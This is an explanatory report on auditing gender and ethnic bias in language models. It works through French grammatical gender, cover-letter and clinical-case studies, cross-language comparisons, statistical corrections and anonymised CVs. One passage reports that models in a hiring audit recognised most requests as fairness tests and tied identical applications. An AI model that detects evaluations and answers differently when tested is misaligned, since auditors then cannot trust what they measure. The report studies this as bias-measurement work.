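| Ambiguous | 1 | 1 |

The first set has a GenderGap of 50 − 20 = 30. The second has a GenderShift of (1 + 1) / 10, or 20 percent. Neutral letters don't count as a shift, because a woman can send them without changing anything.

In the cover-letter study, the GenderGap was 22. The GenderShift was 10 percent for men and 18 percent for women. It was highest when the applicant's gender didn't fit the stereotype for the job, at 52 percent for women applying to drive construction machinery and 42 percent for men applying to work in beauty care. So even an explicit "diplômée" often didn't override the stereotype.

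A model can have a GenderGap of zero and still stereotype. If it writes five letters for nurses in the feminine and five for bricklayers in the masculine, the overall gap is zero even though the occupation determines the gender every time. An auditor should therefore calculate the gap for each occupation as well as overall.

The overall gap also depends on which models a study includes. This probably explains much of the difference between French, where masculine letters were twice as common as feminine ones, and Italian, where they were eight times as common. In Italian, 50 percent of the letters written without a gender cue were masculine and 6.1 percent feminine, but the researchers tested only two models, and the fields differed from the French ones. The only model they tested in both languages, xglm, had a gap of 1 in French and 14 in Italian. The most masculine models, Vigogne in French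 and Cerbero in Italian, had almost the same gap, at 69 and 71, but Cerbero wrote about half of the Italian letters, while Vigogne wrote less than a fifth of the French ones.

### The MascuLead leaderboard

Ducel, André and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing MascuLead*, applied the method to eight more models and published a leaderboard that ranks 14 models by their bias in French. The new models form four pairs, each with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow users' requests. The table shows the GenderGap for prompts without a gender cue.

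| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | 57 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1 | 48 |
| CroissantLLM | −8 | 24 |

The gap rose by more than 30 points in all four pairs. With more than 4,000 letters per model, differences this large can't be due to chance. The result matters because most people use instruction-tuned models.

Part of the increase may come from better writing. A model that stays on topic and in French writes more about the applicant, so it has more chances to use a gendered word. A language detector classified 15 percent of the base Llama's letters as English, and 0.1 percent of the tuned version's. If those English letters all counted as neutral, leaving them out would raise the base model's gap from 33 to about 39, still far below the tuned model's 66.

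Mistral's near-zero score is the least reliable. The language detector classified 40 percent of its letters as English, and others were gibberish. One letter begins in French, from a 30-year-old man, then turns into an English review of a Ford pickup truck. Text without French gender markers counts as neutral and pulls the gap towards zero.

The English letters can't fully explain the small gap. Even if they were all neutral, leaving them out would raise it only from 0.7 to 1.2, so the remaining letters must have been almost evenly divided between masculine and feminine. But many of those were also of poor quality, and a letter that switches out of French after a sentence or two may get its label from a single word. The score is therefore weak evidence of how Mistral would write a usable letter, and the tuned version's gap of 48 is a better guide.

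The GenderShift scores on the MascuLead leaderboard need checking before anyone uses them. xglm scores 33 percent there, but 4 percent in the original cover-letter study. MascuLead's website defines GenderShift the same way as that study, so the definition doesn't explain the difference.

### Testing newer models

MascuLead's *Bias Leaderboard for Neutral Prompts* lists the same 14 models, all dated 29 May 2025. The largest have about seven billion parameters, and none is a leading commercial model. An auditor can test larger or commercial models by uploading texts they have written to the website, which labels them. According to MascuLead's *Evaluate the gender bias of your language models*, the texts must be in French and in the first person, and labelling 9,000 of them takes about 20 minutes.

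*Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025), a workshop submission, tested three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini. The models wrote 4,050 workplace dialogues in French, German and Russian about an employee referred to as "they" in the English prompt. The jobs included equal numbers of mostly male, mostly female and balanced occupations. Masculine forms made up 60 percent of all gender markers.

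This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program counted articles and adjectives throughout the dialogue and assumed that nearly all of them referred to the employee. In French, nouns for things also take gendered articles, as in "le projet" (the project) and "une formation" (a training course). The 60 percent therefore probably includes many words that refer to things, and it isn't the share of employees whom the models made men. The study suggests that a masculine preference persisted in larger models from 2024 and 2025, but measuring its strength would require counting only the words about the employee.

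### Patients in French clinical cases

Medical cases written by a model can be compared with real patients, whereas cover letters have no correct proportion of women and men. Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025), in *Women do not have heart attacks!*, trained seven open models on 2,048 French clinical cases, 48 percent of them about women and 51 percent about men. They had the models write cases for ten disorders from a list of symptoms and the patient's age. They identified the patient as a woman in a third of the prompts and as a man in another third, and gave no gender in the rest.

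10 disorders × 7 models × 3 types of prompt × 100 cases = 21,000 cases

The detection program works better on case reports, with 98 percent accuracy in a check of 350 cases. These reports are written in the third person and repeat "le patient" or "la patiente", so they contain more gender markers than a letter.

When the prompt gave no gender, 64.4 percent of the cases were about men and 33.5 percent about women. The next table compares the share of men with estimates for real patients from a French hospital's records or published research. The last column converts the study's ratios of men to women into percentages.

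| Disorder | Men among real patients (%) | Men among generated patients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 60 | 89 |
| Sickle-cell anaemia | 47 | 87 |
| Bladder cancer | 80 | 83 |
| COVID-19 | 62 | 79 |
| Colon cancer | 50 | 76 |
| Depression | 33 | 64 |

The models generated about eight male heart attack patients for every female one, although the real ratio is three to two. They also generated mostly men with depression and osteoporosis, although most real patients with either disorder are women, and only 30 percent of those with osteoporosis are men. Prostate cancer was the only disorder for which the models produced a smaller share of men than in reality.

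The real figures are an imperfect standard. Doctors sometimes miss heart attacks in women, so women's true share may be higher than 40 percent, which would make the models' error larger. Depression in men often goes undiagnosed, which would make the models' error for depression smaller. The prompts also gave the patient's age, while the estimates cover patients of all ages, so a prompt about a 45-year-old might justify a different proportion. These problems are unlikely to explain a result like the one for sickle-cell anaemia, an inherited disease that affects women and men about equally.

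Stating the patient's gender in the prompt helped a great deal, but about 12 percent of the resulting cases still didn't match it. The GenderShift was highest for breast cancer, at 24 percent, mostly because the models wrote about a woman when the prompt specified a man. Men make up less than 1 percent of breast cancer patients.

Unlike in MascuLead, instruction tuning barely changed how often a model overrode the prompt. The GenderShift was 10.4 percent for the base version of Llama 3.1 and 10.5 percent for the tuned one. The researchers had given both versions the same extra training on clinical cases, which may have evened out earlier differences between them.

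### EuroGEST and the same stereotypes in 30 languages

The detection method doesn't work in English, where the first person shows no gender. To compare languages, an auditor can give the model two finished sentences and check which one it assigns a higher probability. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) provides such a test for English and 29 other European languages. It is based on GEST, an existing set of 3,565 English sentences, such as "I am emotional", that illustrate 16 stereotypes about women and men.

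They used Google Translate for the translations. For French and 19 other languages that mark gender on nouns, adjectives or verbs, they translated every sentence twice, once after "The man said" and once after "The woman said", then removed the introduction. What happened next depended on how far the two translations differed:

- If they were identical, the sentence went into a neutral set.
- If they differed in one word by no more than two letters, like "émotif" and "émotive", they became a matched pair.
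- If they differed more than that, the researchers discarded them.

The last rule excludes both French sentences with two gendered adjectives and pairs such as "directeur" and "directrice". The French test therefore provides little evidence about many job titles. The researchers also removed translations that a quality-scoring program rated too low. Translators who checked 100 sentences per language agreed with 95.9 percent of the gender labels.

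Gender-neutral sentences need an added cue. In English, "I am emotional" is followed by "he said" in one version and "she said" in the other. Neutral French sentences get an equivalent addition, but in the French matched pairs the cue is already inside the sentence.

The model assigns a probability to every token. For each version, the researchers averaged the logarithms of these probabilities, which gives m for the masculine version and f for the feminine one. The masculine rate is then

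masculine rate = e^m / (e^m + e^f)

A rate of 0.5 means no preference. (The first version of the paper prints m and f the wrong way round, which would give the feminine rate.) The stereotype score compares the average rates for two groups of sentences:

stereotype score = rate for stereotypes about men / rate for stereotypes about women

A score above 1 means the model favors the masculine more strongly in sentences such as "I am a leader" than in sentences such as "I am emotional".

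Rowe and colleagues tested 24 models from six families. In all 30 languages, including French and English, the strongest stereotypes were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional. Larger models had stronger stereotypes, and instruction tuning didn't remove them. The order of the stereotypes can be compared across languages more reliably than the other results, because it depends only on comparisons within each language.

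The size of the scores is harder to compare. Models tend to prefer the masculine in French whatever the sentence is about, partly because masculine forms are more common in their training text. Suppose the rates for the two groups of sentences are 0.5 and 0.4 in English, and 0.9 and 0.8 in French. The difference is 0.1 in both languages, but the stereotype score is 1.25 in English and 1.13 in French.

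Averaging log-probabilities over tokens can also distort the result. If a masculine sentence has 10 tokens averaging −2.0 and the feminine version has 11 averaging −1.9, the feminine version scores higher. Yet the masculine sentence is about 2.5 times as likely, because the totals are −20 and −20.9. This matters in French, where the feminine form often has an extra letter that can become an extra token.

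Tests of which of two sentences a model prefers also don't measure what it writes for a user. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't predict whether a model will discriminate in a particular use. The tests are most useful for finding stereotypes that an auditor can then check for in letters or decisions.

### Misgendering a user and deciding about a candidate

A model misgenders a woman if it writes "je suis motivé", the masculine form, in a cover letter she asked for. Giving her application a lower score than a man's identical one is a biased decision. Evidence of one problem isn't evidence of the other, so they need different tests. GenderShift measures misgendering, and the disparity between matched pairs measures bias in decisions.

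Misgendering also occurs in English, but it is harder to define there than in French, where an adjective like "motivé" leaves much less room for doubt. For *Job Unfair*, a wider study of jobs and gender, Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues (2025) had two annotators check 4,500 English and Italian texts for misgendering. They count "she aspires to be a foreman" as an error because the feminine form is "forewoman". That is debatable, since some women use "foreman", just as some French women prefer "directeur". An auditor should decide in advance whether such titles count as errors.

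Researchers often distinguish representational harm, in which a system portrays a group in a demeaning or distorted way, from allocational harm, in which it withholds an opportunity or resource. The MascuLead paper links GenderShift to allocational harm because the user doesn't get the letter she asked for. This stretches the term, since she can correct the gendered ending and nobody has yet refused her anything. But correcting it is extra work, and women have to do it more often than men.

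Misgendering can still lead to a biased decision if nobody corrects the letter. A letter signed "Sophie Martin" that says "je suis motivé" has the same kind of mismatch as two of the versions in the two-by-two design, and a scoring model may mark it down. The model could score correct letters from women and men equally and still put women at a disadvantage, because more of their letters contain errors.

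An auditor can have one model write letters for Sophie and Nicolas, then have an employer's scoring model score them as written and again with the gendered endings corrected. If the gap between their scores disappears after the corrections, it came from the writing model's mistakes in those endings.

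## Comparing results across languages

A model can seem more biased in French than in English only because it recognises gender more often in French. For example, an auditor who runs the same test in both languages could find a disparity of 0.30 points in English and 0.49 in French, even if the gap between how the model treats perceived women and perceived men is the same in both.

### How recognition changes the measured gap

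Suppose a model gives a score of m to anyone it takes for a man and m + d to anyone it takes for a woman. It reads female cues correctly with probability p and male cues with probability q, and it takes everyone else for the opposite gender. The average scores are then

woman's version = p(m + d) + (1 − p)m = m + pd

man's version = qm + (1 − q)(m + d) = m + (1 − q)d

Subtracting the second from the first gives

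measured gap = pd − (1 − q)d = d(p + q − 1)

The table uses d = 0.5 throughout, so the model's treatment of perceived women never changes.

| How the model reads the cues | p | q | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often wrong | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Almost always right | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Takes everyone for a man | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An English profile with only a first name could belong in the first row, while its French translation, which adds eight gendered words, could belong in the second. Better recognition of gender in French might therefore explain part of the difference between the French and English ranking shifts in the Malt benchmark.

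The auditor can reverse the calculation by dividing each gap by p + q − 1. If p and q are both 0.8, a gap of 0.30 ± 0.06 becomes 0.50 ± 0.10. When recognition is poor, the division magnifies the error too much for the result to be useful. If p + q − 1 is only 0.1, a gap of 0.05 ± 0.06 becomes 0.5 ± 0.6.

If the model reads English names correctly 95 percent of the time, the formula implies that perfect recognition would raise the English gap by only 11 percent. Better recognition in French therefore could not by itself explain a French gap twice the size of the English one.

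Many models answer "cannot tell" instead of guessing wrong, which reduces the measured gap less than a wrong guess would. If errors and "cannot tell" answers are equally common for women and men, the measured gap is the true gap d times the share of correct readings minus the share of wrong ones. If d is 0.50 and 80 percent of readings are correct, the measured gap is 0.40 when the other 20 percent are "cannot tell" and 0.30 when they are wrong. The auditor should therefore record wrong readings and "cannot tell" answers separately.

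Economists have the same problem when they study employers, since a gap in callbacks measures the effect of the name on the CV, not of the race an employer perceives. To separate the two, Abel and Burger (2023), in *Unpacking Name-Based Race Discrimination*, asked 1,500 Americans how many out of ten people with a given name belong to each racial group. Participants thought Colin was 77 percent likely to be White and Robert 60 percent, although about 90 percent of them considered White the most likely group for each name. Simulations suggested that recording only the most likely group would have missed about half of the race penalty. A recognition test that records only "woman" or "man" has the same weakness, so it is better to record the model's probability of each answer where possible.

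### Does only perceived gender matter?

The derivation assumes that a cue affects the score only through the gender the model infers. Butler and Homola call the equivalent assumption about race "excludability" in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*.

The assumption is doubtful for names. In Abel and Burger's experiment, participants were 29.6 percentage points less likely to hire a worker they perceived as Black than one they perceived as White. The gap fell to 13.1 points after the researchers accounted for participants' beliefs about the worker's age, education, productivity and character. Some of those beliefs may be prejudices about race, but others may come from the particular name.

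Models also differ in what else they infer from a name. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), four models recognised the intended race of English names in every rating and read 93 percent of the names as the same gender every time. Yet one model rated 93 percent of the names associated with Black Americans as lower-status, while a Qwen model rated none of them that way. The assumption may thus be reasonable for one model and wrong for another, even if both recognise every name.

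Dropping names that few people associate with the intended group can lower the apparent social class of the names that remain. Gaddis (2017) found that Americans were less likely to perceive a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers chose it more often, as with Jalen or Nia, than if less educated ones did, as with DaShawn or Tanisha.

The two-by-two design with Sophie and Nicolas can test whether only perceived gender matters. If so, each version's score depends only on how often the model takes the person for a woman. The next table combines the invented scores from that design with invented recognition results. The two correct versions scored 7.0 and 7.3, so the predicted score is 7.3 − 0.3 × the share of times the model takes the person for a woman.

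| Version | Share read as a woman | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie, feminine grammar | 1.0 | 7.00 | 7.0 |
| Sophie, masculine grammar | 0.6 | 7.12 | 6.7 |
| Nicolas, feminine grammar | 0.3 | 7.21 | 6.8 |
| Nicolas, masculine grammar | 0.0 | 7.30 | 7.3 |

The assumption fails here. Under it, the mismatched versions should score between 7.0 and 7.3, whatever their shares, but both scored lower. Something else must have affected the scores, perhaps the faulty French. If they had matched the predictions, the auditor could divide by p + q − 1 with more confidence. English lacks the grammatical forms, so there the auditor can combine each name with "she" and "he" instead.

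### Large differences without grammatical gender

If the prompt states a person's sex, differences between languages can't come from how well a model recognizes it. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, tested six models this way in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. They told the models that they had decided to hire "Candidate A", gave only the candidate's sex, and asked for ratings on 100 statements such as "She worries about little things". The statements come from HEXACO-100, a personality questionnaire that measures six traits.

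6 models × 4 languages × 2 sexes × 400 runs × 100 statements = 1,920,000 ratings

The largest differences were in Emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The researchers report them as Cohen's d, a different quantity from the d in the derivation:

Cohen's d = (average for women − average for men) / average standard deviation within each sex

The human values come from a survey of 347,192 people in 48 countries, who answered the questionnaire about themselves. The survey didn't cover mainland China, so the value for Chinese is from Hong Kong.

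| Cohen's d for Emotionality | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the US, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro (built for Japan) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
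| HyperCLOVA X (Korea) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

None of the four languages has grammatical gender, yet Claude's value was highest in Korean, while GPT-5.2's was lowest there. A model can therefore behave very differently in two languages for reasons unrelated to grammatical gender, so a larger gap in French than in English isn't in itself evidence that French grammar is the cause.

Gendered grammar could still add to bias in languages that have more of it. Choi and colleagues did not test French or any other language with grammatical gender, so their results can't rule this out.

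*BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) compares the two types of language directly by measuring how much the adjectives differ between stories that models wrote about female and male characters. With Llama 3.1 8B, the adjectives differed more in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. With Qwen 3 8B, the difference was similar in both groups of languages. Separate masculine and feminine spellings of the same adjective are unlikely to explain Llama's result, because they would have increased the difference for Qwen too. More gendered grammar may go with more bias in some models, but not necessarily in all.

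### Why Cohen's d can mislead

The Korean result for Claude is less dramatic than Cohen's d makes it look. Cohen's d rises when the gap between women and men grows, but also when the answers vary less. Multiplying Cohen's d by the standard deviation gives the gap in points on the questionnaire's five-point scale.

| Model and language | Cohen's d | Standard deviation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
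| Claude Opus 4.5, English | 1.49 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Korean | 2.04 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.2, English | 1.76 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2, Korean | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The gap between Claude's ratings of women and men was the same in English and Korean. Its Cohen's d was higher in Korean only because its answers varied less. GPT-5.2's gap, however, was about half as large in Korean as in English. The argument about grammar still holds, but GPT-5.2's results support it more than Claude's do.

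Averaged over the four languages, the gap also remained larger for the three American models (0.33 points) than for the three developed mainly for East Asian languages (0.08).

### Comparing models with people

Claude's Korean value is five times the human one, but the Koreans in the survey described themselves, while Claude judged a stranger knowing only that person's sex. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they are comparing only the sizes of the two values.

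Using self-reports is probably a minor problem. *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100* (Heckman, 2022) summarises a study of 2,868 students in which the difference between women and men in Emotionality was 1.23 in self-reports and 1.28 in reports by close acquaintances. But the acquaintances, unlike the model, had personal knowledge of the people they described.

The standard deviations are a bigger problem. Among people, the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ, but for a model it measures how much 400 answers about the same unknown candidate differ. A model that gave the true Korean averages for women and men every time would have an infinite Cohen's d, because its answers for each gender wouldn't vary.

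Comparing the gaps in points avoids this problem. Heckman gives a typical standard deviation of about 0.60 for people's scores on traits such as Emotionality. With that value, the human gap would be about 0.25 points in South Korea and 0.59 in the United States. Claude's gap of 0.41 points would be about 1.7 times the Korean one, not five times, and smaller than the American one. These estimates are rough because the 0.60 comes from people who took the questionnaire in English.

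Matching the average gap between women and men wouldn't make a model fair. Even if women report more anxiety than men on average, an employer who assumes a particular woman is anxious will often be wrong. For hiring, a gap of zero is a better target, and the human gap is useful mainly for judging how large a model's gap is.

A baseline also depends on whether it measures people's traits or their beliefs about women and men. In *Personality traits across countries*, women scored higher than men on Neuroticism, a related trait from another questionnaire, in all 22 countries, but Cohen's d was only 0.10 to 0.54. Beliefs would be closer to what Choi and colleagues asked of the models. *Towards Gender Harmony Dataset* (Kosakowska-Berezecka, Besta and colleagues, 2024) provides data on such beliefs from 62 countries. An audit in French would also need to choose a population, since people in France,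 Québec and Senegal may hold different beliefs.

### Did every language get the same test?

Translation can change which statements produce the gap. Choi and colleagues ranked the 16 Emotionality statements by how differently each model rated women and men. Claude's English ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with its Japanese ranking but only 0.26 with its Korean ranking. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 16 statements.

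The wording may be partly responsible. One English statement is about being afraid to travel in bad weather, while the official Korean version is about being afraid to fly in it. One version may suggest a woman more strongly than the other.

A model can also match humans overall but differ from them on individual traits. Syn-Pro's Japanese value of 0.54 is close to the human value of 0.47, but the model exaggerated the difference in sentimentality and slightly reversed the difference in anxiety.

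*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) avoids translating prompts by keeping the request in English and telling GPT-5 mini to answer in one of 15 other languages. This works well for testing what a model writes, but a test of a model's decisions still needs a CV in French, because the French grammar has to be in the text the model reads.

As with names, an auditor who drops a difficult job profile from the French set should also drop it from the English set. Otherwise, part of the difference between the French and English results may come from the jobs.

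### How the format of the question affects the result

Besides faulty French, the choice of cue and the sentence around a name can affect a test's results. Tonneau and colleagues found that different cues for the same group led to different average outcomes. Bhetwal and colleagues found that preferences between names depended strongly on the sentence the model had to complete.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) studied how the format of a question affects the way models treat minority applicants. An earlier test on charitable aid had found that models favoured these applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking several together. To see whether this also happens in other areas, the researchers sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of the requests were about hiring, lending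 or emergency medical care. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four applications.

They compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men:

3 areas × 4 comparisons × 3 formats = 36 contrasts

None of the 36 was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the reversal between rating and ranking didn't appear.

The order of the applications mattered at least as much as the names. Being first on the list improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049, though the difference between the two is within the margin of error. Rotating the order, as Rozado did, keeps the position effect from distorting the comparison.

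When four copies of an application differed only in the name, the models always ranked them equal. They also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were avoiding the subject of race. When the researchers asked what such requests were for, the models described 89 percent of them as fairness or bias tests. Only applications of different quality, with the names rotated among them, gave useful results.

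Grammatical gender could distort a comparison between languages. Two versions of an English CV may differ only in the name, while the French versions also differ in their gendered endings. A model could therefore rate the English versions equally but rank one French version above the other, producing a gap only in French.

One of the study's checks was misleading because the Black names were on weaker applications than the White names. After the researchers reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.42 points lower than White ones. But with the original wording, the applications with Black names already averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was close to zero.

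The audit was in English and used only names as cues, so it provides no direct evidence about French grammar, though its methods work in any language. It also didn't measure whether the models recognised the names.

### Correcting for many tests

An audit of several languages, cues and formats involves dozens of tests. At the usual 5 percent significance level, 36 tests produce about two false positives on average even if the model treats everyone alike.

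Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an auditor reports as significant. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with

0.05 × position in the list / number of tests

The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as significant, and so does every smaller one. With 36 tests, the limit for the smallest p-value is about 0.0014.

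In the lending test, the models rated Black applicants 0.045 points higher than White ones, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The p-value of about 0.002 would be convincing for a single test, but the difference was not significant after the correction. The models also rated Black applicants slightly higher in hiring. A small advantage may well exist, so "no significant difference" is a better summary than "no difference".

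Auditors also need to test the difference between languages itself. Suppose the disparity is 0.30 in French and 0.15 in English, each with a standard error of 0.12. The French result is significant and the English one isn't, but the difference between them is 0.15, with a standard error of

√(0.12² + 0.12²) = 0.17

The data therefore provide almost no evidence that the languages differ. If both languages are tested with the same profiles, subtracting the results profile by profile usually gives a smaller error for the difference between them.

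### Showing that a gap is small

A small test can miss a gap. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any gap large enough to matter. The auditor chooses a margin, the smallest gap that would matter, ideally before seeing the results, and then calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the auditor can conclude that any gap is smaller than the margin.

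For hiring ratings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.090 points, the size of the effect in the charitable-aid test. Their interval extended to 0.084, just within the margin. For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions. The first 150 sets of applications were too few to exclude a gap that large, because the interval extended to 0.174. After they added 600 more sets, it extended only to 0.052. The lending and medical rankings were too imprecise to exclude a gap of 0.067.

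An audit can measure some outcomes more precisely than others. Young and Matthews tested how models assess patients' pain, and none of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study was significant after correction. Every difference in pain ratings was statistically equivalent to zero, within a margin of one point out of ten. For decisions about opioids, however, their smaller study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

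To test whether an analysis can detect a disparity, an auditor can plant a gap of known size in the data and check whether the calculation recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted gaps of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.10 in the medical rankings and recovered 0.48, 0.19 and 0.08, but the interval for the smallest included zero. The method therefore detected large gaps reliably, but not gaps as small as those in dispute. Planting a gap in the results tests only the statistics, so the auditor still needs a recognition test to check whether the model detected the cue.

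Models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews measured this variation by rerunning identical prompts, and they recommend reporting it with every audit. It needs to be measured in each language, because a model's answers may vary more in one than in another. The model and its settings must also stay the same across languages, because in their study the same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 percent of responses, depending on the model and how it was run.

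### What to check next

The pattern of results often suggests which explanation to test first.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Gap only when the grammar changes | The model doesn't recognise the names, or it reacts to feminine job titles or to wording that matches the advertisement. | Measure recognition from the name alone. Then change only the job title, and repeat with a neutral advertisement. |
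| Gap only when the name changes | The names differ in age, class or popularity. | Use new names matched on these, or "Madame" and "Monsieur" with the same surname. |
| Gap in only one language | Recognition, translation or chance differs between the languages. | Test the difference between the two gaps, then divide each by p + q − 1. Have native speakers check the profiles with the largest differences. |
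| Gap in only one format | The order matters, scores are too coarse, or the model ties identical texts. | Rotate the order, use profiles of varying quality, and record the probability of "yes". |
| Gap in opposite directions in two languages | The translated jobs or statements differ, or a few names dominate one result. | Compare the results job by job, leaving out one name at a time. |
| No gap anywhere | The model treats everyone alike, misses the cues, or the test is too small. | Measure recognition, plant a disparity and run an equivalence test. |

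## Removing cues and instructing models to ignore them

An organisation whose audit finds a disparity can change the text the model reads or the model's instructions. Deleting names and titles is the simplest change to the text. It works well in languages where little else reveals gender, but in French it leaves most of the cues in place.

### What deletion leaves behind

Here is a short French CV after someone has deleted the name, title, photo and address:

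> Candidature 12. Directrice financière depuis 2019. Comptable de 2013 à 2019. Diplômée en comptabilité. Trésorière d'un club de football féminin. Rigoureuse et motivée.

(Application 12. Finance director since 2019. Accountant from 2013 to 2019. Graduate in accounting. Treasurer of a women's football club. Thorough and motivated.)

Six words still show that the applicant is a woman: "directrice", "financière", "diplômée", "trésorière", "rigoureuse" and "motivée". The heading "Candidate 12" would also show it, because "candidate" is feminine in French. "Féminin" agrees with "football", not with the applicant, but the mention of a women's football club still hints at her gender. That hint remains in an English translation, while the six feminine endings disappear.

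### Inferring gender and origin from anonymous CVs

Correcting the endings may not be enough either. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German CVs from 30 real job-matching profiles. Each profile was paired with 40 names, split equally between women and men and between German and Turkish names, giving 1,200 CVs per model. The researchers then deleted the names and personal details, changed feminine job titles such as "Beraterin" (consultant) to "Berater", and trained a simple program to guess from the remaining words which kind of name the model had been given. Random guesses would be right half the time.

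| Model that wrote the CVs | Gender guessed correctly (%) | Origin guessed correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.5 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0 | 50.0 |

The most reliable clue was "Fachkraft" (specialist), a word for a person of either gender that the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o mini preferred "Fachmann" and Gemini preferred "Profi". The clean-up merged "Fachmann" with the feminine "Fachfrau" but left "Fachkraft" as a separate word, so a more complete word list would have removed part of the leak. Because the models knew the name when they wrote the CV, the result applies to CVs that a model has written or summarised and is weaker evidence about CVs that people write themselves. In French, the epicene word "responsable" would similarly become a cue to a woman if a model used it for women and "directeur" for men.

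Origin is easier to infer when the CV describes a person's life outside work. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups in Singapore to 100 CVs without names. They scored how well models identified the applicants' ethnicity and gender from 0 to 1, counting both missed and wrong identifications. With only the languages added, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 for ethnicity but 0.47 for gender, which is close to guessing. Adding activities raised the gender score to 0.77, and adding volunteering and hobbies raised it to 0.98.

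Deleting the languages doesn't solve the problem. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave every applicant the same language, English, and varied only a few sentences about community work and interests. Nine open models identified the intended background of Australian applicants in about 76 percent of cases. They were always right when the cues were explicit, but with the faintest cues their accuracy ranged from 9 to 69 percent across models.

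The two studies reached different conclusions about whether a model's ability to infer someone's background affects its decisions. Tan and colleagues added details associated with different groups to CVs and measured how often each version beat an otherwise identical CV without them. Across 18 models, the gap between the most and least favoured groups averaged 6.5 percentage points, and applicants with Chinese or Caucasian markers generally did best. Chen and Xiao found differences of less than 0.13 points out of 100 between minority and Anglo applicants. Languages may explain part of the disagreement, because when Tan and colleagues varied only the stated language, all four models in that test chose the Chinese-associated version most often. Tan and colleagues also deliberately chose stereotypical details. A model that can infer someone's background doesn't necessarily discriminate, so an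 employer has to test its decisions on both the anonymous and the original CVs.

### The French trial of anonymous CVs

From November 2009 to November 2010, France's public employment service, Pôle emploi, ran a randomised trial of anonymous CVs with human recruiters in eight departments. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2011) report the results in *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme*. Firms with more than 50 employees could take part when they advertised a job lasting over three months. An adviser first selected suitable candidates, and a random draw then decided whether the firm received their CVs with or without the name, address and date of birth. Because advisers chose the candidates before the draw, the CV format could not influence their choices.

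The researchers grouped together immigrants, people with an immigrant father and residents of deprived urban areas, and compared them with all other candidates. The table shows the percentage of each group that got an interview. The main analysis covers 598 job offers and 1,260 candidates.

| Candidates | CV with name | Anonymous CV |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant background or deprived area | 9.5 | 4.6 |
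| Everyone else | 11.9 | 17.8 |

Anonymity widened the interview gap from 2.4 to about 13 percentage points, the opposite of what the policy's supporters expected. The hiring gap grew by 3.5 points, but that change was not significant at the 5 percent level. The interview gap widened in every check, though the change was not always significant.

Behaghel and colleagues suggest that names and addresses had helped some candidates. A recruiter who sees that someone lives in a deprived area may blame a gap in employment on a lack of jobs there, but without the address, the gap looks bad. Their later article, *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), adds that the firms chose to take part. According to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by a research network that runs such trials, these firms were more likely to interview and hire minority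 candidates from ordinary CVs than the firms that declined. The trial is therefore good evidence that anonymity can backfire with well-disposed recruiters, but not of what would happen if the law forced hostile ones to use it.

A language model might make similar allowances. In the Malt experiment, Gemini penalised Arabic men slightly less than European men for lacking experience, and deleting the name would remove that advantage.

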